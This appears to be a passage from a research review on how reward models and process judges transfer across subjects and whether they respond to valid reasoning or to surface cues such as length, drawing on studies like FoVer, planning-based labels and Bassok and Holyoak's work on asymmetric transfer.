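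| Subject being judged | Mathematics-trained model: outcome | Mathematics-trained model: process | Science-trained model: outcome | Science-trained model: process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 81.2 | 93.8 | 67.1 | 86.2 |
| Code | 87.2 | 93.7 | 90.9 | 97.1 |
| Science | 60.9 | 56.2 | 59.1 | 78.5 |
| Following instructions | 77.8 | 64.2 | 84.6 | 71.0 |

Checking the process helped both models in mathematics and code but made both worse at judging whether a text followed instructions, probably because a model can plan in its reasoning to follow an instruction and then break it in the final text. In science, checking the process helped only the model that had trained on science, which suggests that checking individual steps requires more knowledge of the subject than judging the result. But each model judged its own solutions, so its skill at judging is hard to separate from how hard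 its solutions were to judge.

### Labels from a proof checker

If noisy labels limit process judges, exact labels should help. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, obtained exact labels from programs that check formal logic and proofs. Their method, FoVer, trains a judge on arguments written entirely in symbols, then uses it on arguments in ordinary language.

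One of their examples has three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. The task is to establish C. To make it concrete, let A mean that it is raining, B that the road is wet, and C that the road is slippery. A language model offers two steps:

1. It is raining, and rain makes the road wet, so the road is wet.
2. The road is wet, and rain makes the road wet, so the road is slippery.

A program called Z3 checks each step by looking for a case in which everything the step relies on is true and its conclusion is false. Step 1 has no such case, so its label is "correct". For step 2, Z3 tests whether B ∧ (¬A ∨ B) ∧ ¬C can be true. It can be true if the road is wet but not slippery, so the label is "incorrect". The conclusion of step 2 does follow from the original premises, but the step cites the wrong one, and the label records only whether the step is valid.

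Kamoi and colleagues collected 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong. Half of the steps came from logic problems of this kind, and the other half from formal proofs of answers to school word problems, which they checked step by step with a program called Isabelle. They trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to label each step, and compared them with the same models prompted to do so without this training.

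In ordinary mathematics, the trained judges were clearly better at telling right steps from wrong ones. On ProcessBench, the chance that a judge scored a randomly chosen right step above a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 67% to 77% for Llama and from 76% to 86% for Qwen. Both gains were statistically significant. The practical benefit was smaller when the judges chose the best of seven solutions. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 53.0% to 54.7% for Llama and from 64.8% to 66.2% for Qwen, and these gains were also significant. On two tests of logic in ordinary language, average accuracy rose from 48.9% to 50.6% for Llama and from 54.2% to 56.6% for Qwen, but these gains were not significant.

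Kamoi and colleagues also tried tasks that look very different from the training material. ANLI and HANS test natural-language inference, or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. HANS is designed to catch readers who rely on shared words and so might think that "the lawyer paid the actor" implies "the actor paid the lawyer". MMLU-Pro-NoMath contains exam questions that need little mathematics. The last three tasks are puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain over the untrained model.

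| Task | Llama, untrained | Llama, FoVer | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, FoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 26.4% | 30.0% | 32.4% | 30.8% |
| HANS | 69.2% | 81.2%* | 84.4% | 86.0% |
| MMLU-Pro-NoMath | 56.8% | 54.8% | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| Working out when someone was free | 90.4% | 97.2%* | 91.2% | 92.4% |
| Tracking objects as people swap them | 90.0% | 96.0%* | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Sorting words | 41.6% | 46.8%* | 28.8% | 29.6% |

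The Llama judge improved significantly on four of the six tasks, and the Qwen judge on none. The untrained models did about equally well on the scheduling and object-tracking puzzles, so Qwen had no head start there, but its seven solutions may have left the judge less to choose from. A newer model, Qwen 3 4B, also gained little. Its average over five tests, including GSM8K, rose from 86.5% to 87.2%.

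### A sense of validity, or better use of the backbone?

In one example from Kamoi and colleagues, the trained judge seems to be really checking the reasoning. The problem asks when Sarah could have gone to an art show, and states that Lisa saw her working at the office from 11am to 2pm. A solution wrongly concludes that 11am to 2pm is the only option that fits. The untrained Llama model scored this step 0.94, and the trained one scored it 0.06. The formal training data included nothing about timetables, so the judge seems to have become better at comparing a conclusion with a stated fact.

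The trained judge also became stricter, sometimes unhelpfully. In another solution, a step rounds 5.444… to 5.44, which doesn't affect the answer. The trained judge lowered its score for that step from 1.00 to 0.68. Such rounding would be an error in a formal proof, but it is usually acceptable in ordinary mathematics.

Several results suggest that the training mostly helped Llama use abilities it already had. Training on 10,000 steps worked about as well as training on 40,000, which is surprising if the judge was learning a new skill. Two judges built on the same Llama model but trained on ordinary mathematics also improved significantly on HANS, to 77.6% and 74.4%, and one reached 98.8% on the scheduling puzzles. So some of the benefit doesn't require training on formal logic. There was also no control trained on shuffled labels, so part of the gain may come from learning how to give a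 verdict.

Llama improved where the problem states all the relevant facts, as in the puzzles and HANS, but not on exam questions, where a judge has to know the subject. This suggests that training on exact labels can make some models better at checking a step against stated premises. It doesn't give them the facts they need to judge reasoning in law or medicine.

Mixing the two kinds of formal data helped most on unfamiliar tasks. The Llama judge scored 81.2% on HANS after training on both logic problems and proofs, compared with 75.2% after training on logic problems alone and 76.8% on proofs alone. But the mixture did worse than logic problems alone on a test of ordinary-language logic (41.2% against 46.0%), and worse than proofs alone on GSM8K (88.4% against 90.4%). Kamoi and colleagues therefore suggest that someone who wants a judge for one particular subject, and has training data for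 it, may do better to train on that data alone.

### Labels from a planner

Pisano and Navigli used another source of exact labels: planning problems, such as stacking blocks in a given order. A planning program finds the shortest solution and grades every possible move. A move that breaks the rules, such as lifting a block with another on top of it, gets 0. A move on a shortest route to the goal gets 1, and dead ends and detours get marks in between. They translated the moves into English sentences and added them to PRM800K. The table shows F1 scores for finding the first wrong step in MR-Ben, the test that covers several subjects.

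| Subject | Llama: PRM800K | Llama: with planning | Qwen: PRM800K | Qwen: with planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 39.3 | 44.4 | 47.5 | 53.6 |
| Physics | 30.7 | 42.1 | 40.0 | 45.0 |
| Chemistry | 27.3 | 36.4 | 29.7 | 37.6 |
| Biology | 25.0 | 36.6 | 21.9 | 27.1 |
| Medicine | 24.0 | 35.5 | 23.9 | 30.0 |
| Logic | 22.4 | 28.1 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

Both judges improved in every subject, which is broader transfer than FoVer achieved. Problems about moving blocks contain no medical knowledge, so the judges must have gained something other than knowledge. Pisano and Navigli examined 100 cases and found that the judges trained on planning were better at catching unjustified assumptions, incorrectly set up problems and calculation errors. They suggest that this is because every planning move has explicit conditions that must hold first.

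The improvement may also come from the amount of data, since adding the planning data doubled the training set and no judge was trained on an equal amount of extra mathematics for comparison. The judges may also have become more likely to reject any solution. On the MATH problems in ProcessBench, the share of errors the Llama judge found rose from 46% to 54%, but the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 58% to 55%. Greater strictness is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because the judge also has to identify the right step. Judges trained on planning data alone were mostly worse than those trained on PRM800K.

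The same experiments show that the PRM800K judge's score of only 8.8 in logic came largely from how its training used the labels, which makes that score weaker evidence against general transfer from mathematics. The training counted steps marked "neutral" as correct. When Pisano and Navigli kept "neutral" as a separate grade and trained the judge to predict a number, its score in logic rose to 22.4, about the same as in biology and medicine. Even then, the judge was far weaker in logic than in mathematics.

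### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

Lee and colleagues trained all their judges to imitate examples. Newer generative judges often learn by reinforcement learning instead, with a reward for each correct verdict. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained judges this way to choose the better of two responses, starting from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They added mathematics, code and safety data one after another. Safety here includes refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

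| Training data | Accuracy in mathematics | Accuracy in code | Accuracy in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Mathematics | 96.4% | 91.6% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics and code | 94.0% | 93.4% | 68.0% |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 92.6% | 93.8% | 82.2% |

Training on mathematics alone helped with code, which fits the results of Chen and colleagues for process reward models, but it made the judge worse at safety, a case of negative transfer. A judge that has learned to prefer the response with correct working may well prefer a correct answer to a question that a model ought to refuse. Adding the other two kinds of data then lowered the judge's mathematics score by nearly four points.

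VersaPRM, by contrast, improved in mathematics when its training covered more subjects. The difference may be that VersaPRM's 14 subjects all share one standard, a correct answer with sound reasons, while safety has a different one. If so, mixing subjects is harmless or helpful as long as the standard for a good solution is the same in all of them.

To avoid the conflict, Su and colleagues trained a specialist judge for each of the three areas, then used them to teach a single student judge. When the student writes a check, the specialist for that area scores each word by how likely the specialist would have been to write it. The student nearly matched the specialists in mathematics and code, and did better than the specialist in safety.

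This helped much less in areas outside the training data. On ordinary chat, where guessing would be right half the time, the untrained model chose the better response 59.4% of the time, the judge trained on mixed data 58.1%, and the student 61.0%. In creative writing, the student was 5.3 points better than the mixed-data judge at picking the best of several texts, but 2.8 points worse at comparing two. Training on mathematics, code and safety therefore improved these judges a good deal in those areas, but taught them very little about what makes a conversation or a story good.

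## Why can transfer work in one direction and fail in the other?

Training on mathematics helped several judges with code, but training on code wouldn't necessarily help them with mathematics. Learning can carry over well from one subject to another but hardly at all in reverse, which psychologists call asymmetric transfer. The best-known demonstration used two school topics that are mathematically the same.

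### A growing tree and an accelerating car

A tree's diameter increases by the same amount each month, from 8 mm to 56 mm over 24 months. How much does it grow per month? A racing car speeds up uniformly from 44 to 55 metres per second over 11 seconds. What is its acceleration?

Bassok and Holyoak (1989), in *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics*, used matched pairs of problems like these. American schools teach the first kind in algebra, as an arithmetic progression (a sequence that rises by a constant amount), and the second in physics, as constant acceleration. Teachers and textbooks seldom mention that the two are related.

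| Part of the problem | Algebra | Tree | Physics | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | First term, a₁ | 8 mm | Initial speed, vᵢ | 44 m/s |
| Final value | Last term, aₙ | 56 mm | Final speed, v_f | 55 m/s |
| Number of increases | n − 1 | 24 | Time in seconds, t | 11 |
| Size of each increase | Common difference, d | ? | Acceleration, a | ? |
| Equation | aₙ = a₁ + (n − 1)d | d = 48/24 = 2 mm | v_f = vᵢ + at | a = 11/11 = 1 m/s each second |

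In the first experiment, six able ninth-graders mastered a chapter on arithmetic progressions and another six mastered one on constant acceleration. The next day the experimenters told them that they were about to start a new topic and, without mentioning any connection, gave them three problems from the other subject as a pretest.

| | Algebra students on physics problems | Physics students on algebra problems |
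|---|---|---|
| Used the method they had learned | 13 of 18 problems | 2 of 18 problems |
| Correct answers | 94% | 94% |
| Average time on problems asking for a total | 2.07 minutes | 3.89 minutes |

The two groups' answers were equally good, and the asymmetry appeared only when Bassok and Holyoak looked at the students' methods. The physics students could solve these problems without their new equations because ordinary arithmetic also works, though more slowly. One problem asks for the total length of nine metal rods whose lengths increase steadily from 6 feet to 10 feet. Someone who recognises a progression multiplies the average length by the number of rods, 8 × 9 = 72 feet. Someone who doesn't can work out that each rod is half a foot longer than the last and add up all nine.

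Accuracy could hide the same thing in judges, as it did with the three imaginary judges of blood-group solutions.

### Conditions for using what one knows

The students talked aloud as they worked. The algebra students treated the physics problems as the kind they already knew, and immediately labelled the first term and the common difference. Only one physics student saw any connection. Working on the tree problem, she said it was "something like acceleration", took 8 mm as "the beginning speed", and decided to try the formula without being sure it applied. On the next problem she spoke more generally of a "first amount".

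Bassok and Holyoak explain the difference by proposing that people store a method together with its conditions of applicability, the circumstances in which they think it can be used. An algebra student learns something like "if a quantity keeps rising by a constant amount, try these equations". A physics student learns something like "if something is moving and its speed changes by a constant amount each second, try these equations". The car problem meets the algebra student's condition, but the tree problem doesn't meet the physics student's. The algebra condition covers every case that the physics condition covers and more, so transfer works only from algebra to physics.

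Physics lessons strengthen the narrower condition. The variables have names such as "acceleration", and their units matter because metres per second multiplied by seconds gives metres, whereas the number of terms in a progression has no units. Physics students are right to attend to these details, but doing so makes it harder for them to see that the equations also apply to a problem about a tree.

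A second experiment tested whether problems about motion are simply hard to learn from. Bassok and Holyoak taught progressions as algebra to 22 college students, but each student saw word problems about only one kind of content. Those who had practised on money or on numbers of people then used the method on 75% of motion problems. Those who had practised on motion used it on 85% of problems about money or people. The asymmetry had disappeared, so the obstacle in the first experiment must have been the way physics lessons present the equations. (The course had 89 students, and those who attended all four sessions may have been the keener ones.)

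The third experiment varied what students read just before the test. All 32 had studied progressions. Some then read only a short introduction to the physics problems, some read five pages about science in general, and some read five pages explaining the concepts of motion without equations. The first two groups used the algebra method on 59% of the problems, and the group that read about motion used it on 35%. Reading about motion apparently made students think motion was relevant to the solution, though a third of that group still used the method. The groups did not differ reliably in correct answers, so comparing accuracy alone would again not have revealed the effect.

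*The Effect of Alternative Representations of Relational Structure on Analogical Access* (Clement, 1990) further supports this explanation. People studied short passages about imaginary creatures and objects, and two days later tried to match them to new passages with the same underlying structure. In the general wording of one passage, a creature "tests the available mineral supply" at each new spot, while in the specific wording it sees how much feldspar it can loosen with a few wriggles of its underbelly. People who read the general wording found significantly more of the correct matches and made fewer matches based on superficial resemblance. Clement changed the wording of both the old and the new passages, so the experiment can't separate the effect of how people stored the old ones from the effect of how they read the new ones.

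Training on mathematics may not always transfer to other subjects. A judge may have learned from it only to redo every multiplication, a rule as tied to its content as anything the physics students learned. That would fit the small gains that mathematics-trained judges make in law. A judge could learn a more widely applicable check, such as one for circular arguments, from either subject.

The explanation also shows why distance between subjects isn't enough to predict transfer. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared the kinds of reasoning step that appear in different domains. The difference was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and subjects that depend on knowledge, and 0.69 between code and those subjects. This might help explain why mathematics would transfer to biology better than code does, but not why transfer from mathematics to biology would work better than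 the reverse, because the measure is the same in both directions.

### The transfer ratio and how it can mislead

Comparing raw gains is unfair if one subject is easier to improve in than the other. The transfer ratio from A to B allows for this:

gain on B from training on A ÷ gain on B from training on B.

Both gains are measured against the same untrained judge. Suppose it is right 60% of the time in both mathematics and biology. After training on mathematics, it scores 80% in mathematics and 70% in biology. A second copy, trained on biology, scores 80% in biology and 64% in mathematics. The ratio from mathematics to biology is 10/20 = 0.5, and from biology to mathematics it is 4/20 = 0.2. The table compares this case with three other invented cases in which the apparent asymmetry is false. Gains are in percentage points.

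| Situation | Biology gain, trained on biology | Biology gain, trained on mathematics | Mathematics gain, trained on mathematics | Mathematics gain, trained on biology | Ratio, mathematics to biology | Ratio, biology to mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real asymmetry | 20 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Less headroom in biology | 8 | 4 | 24 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noisy labels in biology | 10 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
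| Backbone pretrained on mathematics | 20 | 4 | 20 | 16 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Headroom is the gap between the starting score and the best score any judge could reach on the available solutions. In the second row, biology has a third as much headroom as mathematics. The ratios are equal, even though the raw gains from transfer, 4 and 12, make biology look like much better preparation. The correction fails if judges reach the best possible score. If no judge could gain more than 4 points in biology, training on either subject might gain all 4, and the ratio would then be 1.0 however much better the judge trained on biology was.

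In the third row, the skills transfer equally well in both directions, so both ratios would be 0.5 if the labels were equally good. But the biology labels contain so many mistakes that training on them produces only half the gain on every test. This lowers the biology-to-mathematics ratio to 0.25. It also halves the gain on biology from training on biology, which is the denominator of the mathematics-to-biology ratio, so that ratio doubles to 1, four times the other.

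More generally, let q be the quality of a subject's labels and s the true transfer between the subjects, and suppose gains are proportional to both. The ratio from mathematics to biology is then s × q(mathematics)/q(biology), and the ratio in the other direction is s × q(biology)/q(mathematics). Dividing the first by the second gives the square of the ratio of the qualities, so comparing the two directions exaggerates the effect of bad labels. Multiplying them cancels the qualities and gives s², so the square root of the product is the true transfer. In the third row, this is √(1.0 × 0.25) = 0.5. Real gains won't follow such a simple rule exactly, but the calculation is a useful check on a claimed asymmetry.

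In the fourth row, the backbone could already judge mathematics well and only needed to learn how to give a verdict. Training on biology teaches it that, so it gains 16 points in mathematics without learning anything about reasoning. A copy trained on shuffled marks would reveal this by gaining about 16 points too. If researchers measure all gains from that copy instead of from the untrained judge, the ratio from biology to mathematics falls to zero.

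The ratio also depends on what is measured. In Bassok and Holyoak's first experiment, the ratio for use of the learned method is 0.81 from algebra to physics and 0.12 from physics to algebra. For correct answers, with the pretests as baselines, the ratios are 0.67 and 0.80, so the asymmetry reverses. The last two figures are based on differences of two to five answers, and are mainly evidence that accuracy was the wrong thing to measure.

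### Asymmetry in models that solve problems

Much of the recent evidence on asymmetry concerns solvers, which are models trained to solve problems themselves. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, each on 5,000 problems from one of four domains, and then tested every copy on all four. The logic problems were about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. The table shows gains in percentage points.

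| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The transfer ratio is 0.81 from science to mathematics but 0.33 from mathematics to science. The gap is larger between logic and mathematics, at 0.94 from logic to mathematics and 0.12 in the other direction. Every other domain transferred to mathematics, but mathematics transferred relatively little to them. In the experiments on students, by contrast, algebra was the subject that transferred to others.

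Yang and colleagues suspect that the model was pretrained on so much mathematics that further training on almost anything brought out an ability it already had. If so, this case resembles the fourth row of the invented examples. They had no control that could confirm this explanation, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of pretraining, shared knowledge and the training process.

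The science scores also call for caution. The test, GPQA, has four answer choices per question, so guessing should score about 25%, but the models started at 8% to 11% and the one trained on mathematics reached only 19.6%. A model that scores below chance is probably often failing to give its answer in a form the grading program can read, and some of the gains must come from fixing this. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found the reverse problem in a base model, whose output became so rigid after training on code that correct answers to other kinds of problem were hard to extract. After the same training, a version that had already learned to follow instructions mostly improved on other tasks. Poor formatting can therefore look like a failure to transfer.

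The order of training also mattered when Yang and colleagues trained some models on one domain after another. They scored these models in a separate evaluation, so the figures don't match those in the table.

| Training | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| One subject only, tested on that subject | 82.8% | 38.3% |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3% | 40.8% |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8% | 25.4% |

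Training on mathematics first did no harm and may have helped slightly with science. Training on mathematics second cut science accuracy by a third, and the model also ended up worse at mathematics. With three domains, average accuracy ranged from 56% when the order was science, mathematics, then logic to 70% when it was logic, mathematics, then science. Mixing all three from the start gave 72%. So a measured asymmetry between two subjects may partly reflect which one the model learned last.

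An apparent difference between subjects can also come from the kind of reward. Developers usually train models on mathematics with a program that checks answers, and on open-ended conversation with a learned reward model, so the subject and the reward change together. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied them separately and found that both contributed to the asymmetry. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved performance on mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics with an answer checker. Improvement on open-ended tasks required a reward model, and was greater when the prompts were more open-ended. With an answer checker, progress on those tasks levelled off whatever the prompts were.

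When one model learns by imitating another, transfer can also depend on the teacher. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model corrected a student model's own attempts at problems. When both came from the same base model, training on mathematics brought the student close to the teacher's level in code, and training on code or science brought it close in mathematics. When they came from different base models, much less carried over. One teacher was good at mathematics but worse than its student at science, and the student's science scores fell whether it trained on mathematics or science problems. Many generative judges learn from checks written by another model, so a judge's failure in a new subject could also come from its teacher.

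These studies suggest where to look for asymmetry in judges and which false causes to rule out. They can't show how judges transfer, because the ability to solve problems and the ability to judge reasoning may not transfer equally well across domains.

### What researchers have measured for judges

Two studies have tested judges in both directions between a pair of domains. In *MASPRM*, judges transferred about equally well between MATH and GSM8K, relative to the gain from training on the same kind of problem. The MATH judge added 11.1 points on GSM8K, where such training added 20.4, a ratio of 0.54. The GSM8K judge added only 5.4 points on MATH, but such training also added less there, at 9.3 points, so the ratio was 0.58. For a second pair, the exam questions of MMLU and the reading and logic questions of LogiQA, the ratio was 0.59 both ways. The baseline is not an untrained judge, so the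 gains include whatever a judge learns from any training at all. The study did not test transfer between the two mathematics sets and the other two.

The other study compares mathematics with code. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small generative judges that read several solutions together and pick the best. They trained one judge on mathematics and another on code, both starting from Qwen3-1.7B. The table shows how many points each judge gained over the same model without this training when choosing among eight solutions. The mathematics figures are averages over three competition tests.

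| Model that wrote the solutions | Mathematics gain, trained on mathematics | Mathematics gain, trained on code | Code gain, trained on code | Code gain, trained on mathematics | Ratio, mathematics to code | Ratio, code to mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.9 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

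Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that transfer is stronger from mathematics to code. The ratios support this, but training on code always raised mathematics scores by more raw points than training on mathematics raised code scores.

Neither comparison is convincing. All the code gains are about two points or less, so dividing by them gives very unstable ratios. The 2.0 in the second row would mean that training on mathematics was twice as good for code as training on code, but the two judges were only 0.7 points apart. The mathematics tests are also small, and scores on them typically varied by two to five points between runs.

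Choosing perfectly among solutions from the 1.7-billion-parameter model would have added about 23 points in mathematics and 11 in code. Training on mathematics achieved 60% of the possible gain in mathematics, while training on code achieved only 20% of the possible gain in code, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the small code gains. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that choosing between programs is harder, and that the code labels are noisier because a program with a bug can pass a limited set of tests. Noisy code labels would raise the ratio from mathematics to code and lower the one from code to mathematics, which is the pattern in the table. The geometric mean of the two ratios is about 0.5 in the first row, so the results are compatible with equal transfer in both directions.

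Other studies have tested only one direction. Chen and colleagues found that a judge trained on mathematics did at least as well on code as one trained on code, but they did not test the code judge on mathematics. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer from code. Its reward model, trained on code, scored 3.3 points higher than existing reward models on code and 2.7 points higher on average in general and reasoning tasks, but the study had no equivalent judge trained on mathematics. *ReCode* (2025) made a reward model used for code part of the reward for training a solver on mathematics, and the solver did 7.4% better, in relative terms, than one trained without it. Together these results show that judges can transfer in both directions between mathematics and code, but not which direction is stronger, because the judges, tests and baselines all differ.

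Nobody appears to have published a full transfer matrix for judges, in which a judge trained on each subject grades solutions in every subject. Such matrices do exist for solvers. The four-domain study has one, and *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) has another, which tests models trained in each of six social environments on all six. Training on one price-negotiation task raised the score on a second from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on the second raised the score on the first from 0.318 to 0.502. The study of four kinds of judge trained some judges on single subjects, but tested each of these only on the subject it was trained on.

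A useful matrix for mathematics, code, biology and law would need four judges with the same backbone, trained on equal numbers of solutions with equally reliable labels. It would also need a control trained on shuffled labels for each subject, and several runs of each judge and control, since the differences that matter may be only a few points. Equally reliable labels would be the hardest to obtain, because in law someone would have to pay experts to mark thousands of arguments.

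## Do judges respond to valid reasoning or to its surface features?

A transfer matrix would show how well a judge does in a new subject, but not whether it checks the arguments or relies on surface cues. To test this, researchers alter one feature of a solution at a time and see whether the judge's score changes when it should.

### How a judge learns a cue

Suppose people pick the better answer from each of many pairs, and 80% of the time they pick the longer one. A judge trained on their choices can match 80% of them just by counting words, as Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM*. People may have preferred the longer answers because they were more thorough, but the training data doesn't include their reasons.

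Training still rewards the judge for learning to check the reasoning. If it always gives the longer answer a probability of 0.8, its average logarithmic penalty is 0.50, against 0.69 for guessing, and checking the reasoning would lower the penalty further. But a judge that can check will still use length, because length is still evidence. If its check favours the shorter answer by odds of 19 to 1, length favours the longer one by 4 to 1, and the two kinds of evidence are independent, the combined odds are 19 to 4 in favour of the shorter answer, and the judge picks it. When the check favours neither answer, the judge picks the longer one. That will happen more often in subjects it has learned little about, so the same judge could check arguments in mathematics and go largely by length in law.

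More data of the same kind may not help. Liu and colleagues show that if a cue and real quality always occur together, no amount of training data can reveal which of them people were responding to. Both answers in a training pair also address the same question, so there are no pairs in which a polished answer to the wrong question loses. Liu and colleagues therefore add pairs that include answers to other questions. An answer written for the question beats one that wasn't, however well presented, and two answers written for other questions count as a tie. This raised the accuracy of a judge built on Gemma 2 9B from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench, a common test of reward models. The added pairs teach a judge that an answer must fit its question, but they don't teach it to check whether the steps follow, because it can usually identify an answer to another question by vocabulary alone.

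Length is the best-known surface cue, but *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also lists the number of paragraphs, bold type and exclamation marks. The effect of a cue can be difficult to remove. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the scores of one 8-billion-parameter reward model had a correlation of 0.37 with length. This doesn't prove a bias, because longer answers may be better, but a correction meant to remove the effect of length raised the correlation to 0.44 on a new set of answers.

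Tests of judges can also reward surface cues. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, built simple predictors that used only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting to pick which of two answers a public test counted as better. Guessing would be right half the time, but the predictors were right on 67.4% of pairs in MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes, and on 62.4% in RewardBench. RewardBench's makers had tried to stop judges from benefiting from a preference for long answers. As a result, the better answer is the longer one in only 40.3% of pairs, so a judge that always picks the shorter answer scores 59.7%. Two judges that are equally good at assessing reasoning could therefore score quite differently on RewardBench if one prefers shorter answers.

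### Taking the question away

A judge needs the question to assess whether a solution answers it. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for four mathematics judges with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the candidate solutions the same and changed only the judge's input. The two Skywork judges, which are process reward models, chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics. The two Llama judges chose among eight solutions from a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four mathematics tests.

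| What the judge saw | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama, outcome | Llama, process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge used | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and whole solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Solution with a different question | 65.4 | 64.7 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
| Question and second half of solution | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
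| Question and first half of solution | 64.6 | 64.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that judges mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the question matters less than people assume. Without the question, the score fell only from 66.5 to 66.1, but the judge had added just 2.1 points in the first place, so it lost about a fifth of its benefit. Even that figure is uncertain, because on one of the four tests, which has 500 problems, the same judge did slightly better without the question (86.0% against 85.4%, a difference of three problems). The Llama judges had added more points, of which the outcome judge lost 3.0 out of 10.4 and the process judge 1.9 out of 8.2.

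Most of the benefit remained, partly because a solution often restates its question or reveals most of it. Someone who saw only the faulty cable solution could check that $10 and $8 make $18, and that $60 minus $18 is $42. But they couldn't find the actual mistake, because the price of Hulu and Disney Plus, $10 each, appears only in the question. Removing the question should therefore hurt judges most when mistakes come from misreading it. The Llama outcome judge's results fit this, since it lost 6.1 points on the word problems of GSM8K and 2.4 on the more technical problems of MATH500.

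The judges do use the question when there is one. Replacing it with a different question removed nearly all of the larger Skywork judge's benefit and made both Llama judges slightly worse than no judge at all. Even a judge that understood everything would do no better here, because every candidate is wrong for the new question. It would reject them all, and its choice among them would be more or less random. The drop therefore doesn't show that judges value consistency over understanding, although Xu and colleagues see it as further evidence of this.

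Changing the numbers in the question altered the smaller Skywork judge's scores even more than swapping the question did, especially on GSM8K. This is the right reaction, because a solution that uses $10 as the price of Netflix is wrong if the price in the question is now $12.

The tests with missing steps are hard to interpret for a similar reason, since half an argument is worse than a whole one and should score lower. They do show that the Skywork judges rely more on the second half of a solution. Given only the first half, the judges were hardly better than no judge, while the second half alone preserved at least half of their benefit. The second half includes the final answer, but the judges can't be using only that, because showing the smaller judge the final answer alone changed its scores more than any other cut.

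Consistency is a large part of validity, so a judge that caught every step that didn't follow from the ones before it would be doing most of its job. The worry is that judges respond instead to text whose parts only look as if they belong together. Testing this requires inserting a fault into a solution that otherwise reads just as well, which Xu and colleagues didn't do.

### New words and new faults

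In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o alter solutions from ProcessBench, the set of mathematics solutions with expert marks, and compared the scores before and after. Four kinds of change kept the reasoning the same, and four altered the question or the reasoning. The team tested two process reward models, one from Qwen and the larger Skywork judge, each with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1.

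| Change | Qwen judge | Skywork judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Solution made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Order changed within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

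Changes of wording barely affected either judge, so these two seem largely free of the old preference for long-winded answers. Changes that should matter affected them much more, but unevenly. The Skywork judge lowered its scores only a little when a solution contained a false assumption. The Qwen judge gave many of those solutions a score near zero but left others almost unchanged. It also missed many swapped questions, even though its scores were high enough to fall, as they did sharply when the numbers changed. Which judge is worse at noticing swapped questions is unclear because the paper's results conflict. According to the text and one graph, the Skywork judge usually lowered its score by about 0.8 and the Qwen judge by almost nothing, which doesn't match the averages in the table.

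The judges differ partly because their scores mean different things. Qwen trained its judge to find the first wrong step, and a solution's score is its lowest step score. The Skywork judge estimates how likely the solution is to end correctly. In one example, a problem about remainders, GPT-4o added the assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20. If no later step depends on this assumption, the answer will still be right, so a high Skywork score and a low Qwen score would both be reasonable.

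Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models are "fluency detectors" and don't verify reasoning. Their rewording tests can't support this, because GPT-4o turned fluent solutions into other fluent solutions, so a judge of either fluency or validity should have kept its scores. A judge that gave every solution 0.7 would also pass. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the stability of a judge's scores under harmless changes puts no upper or lower bound on how often it detects harmful ones. A better test would be to make the wording of valid solutions clumsy and check whether their scores fall.

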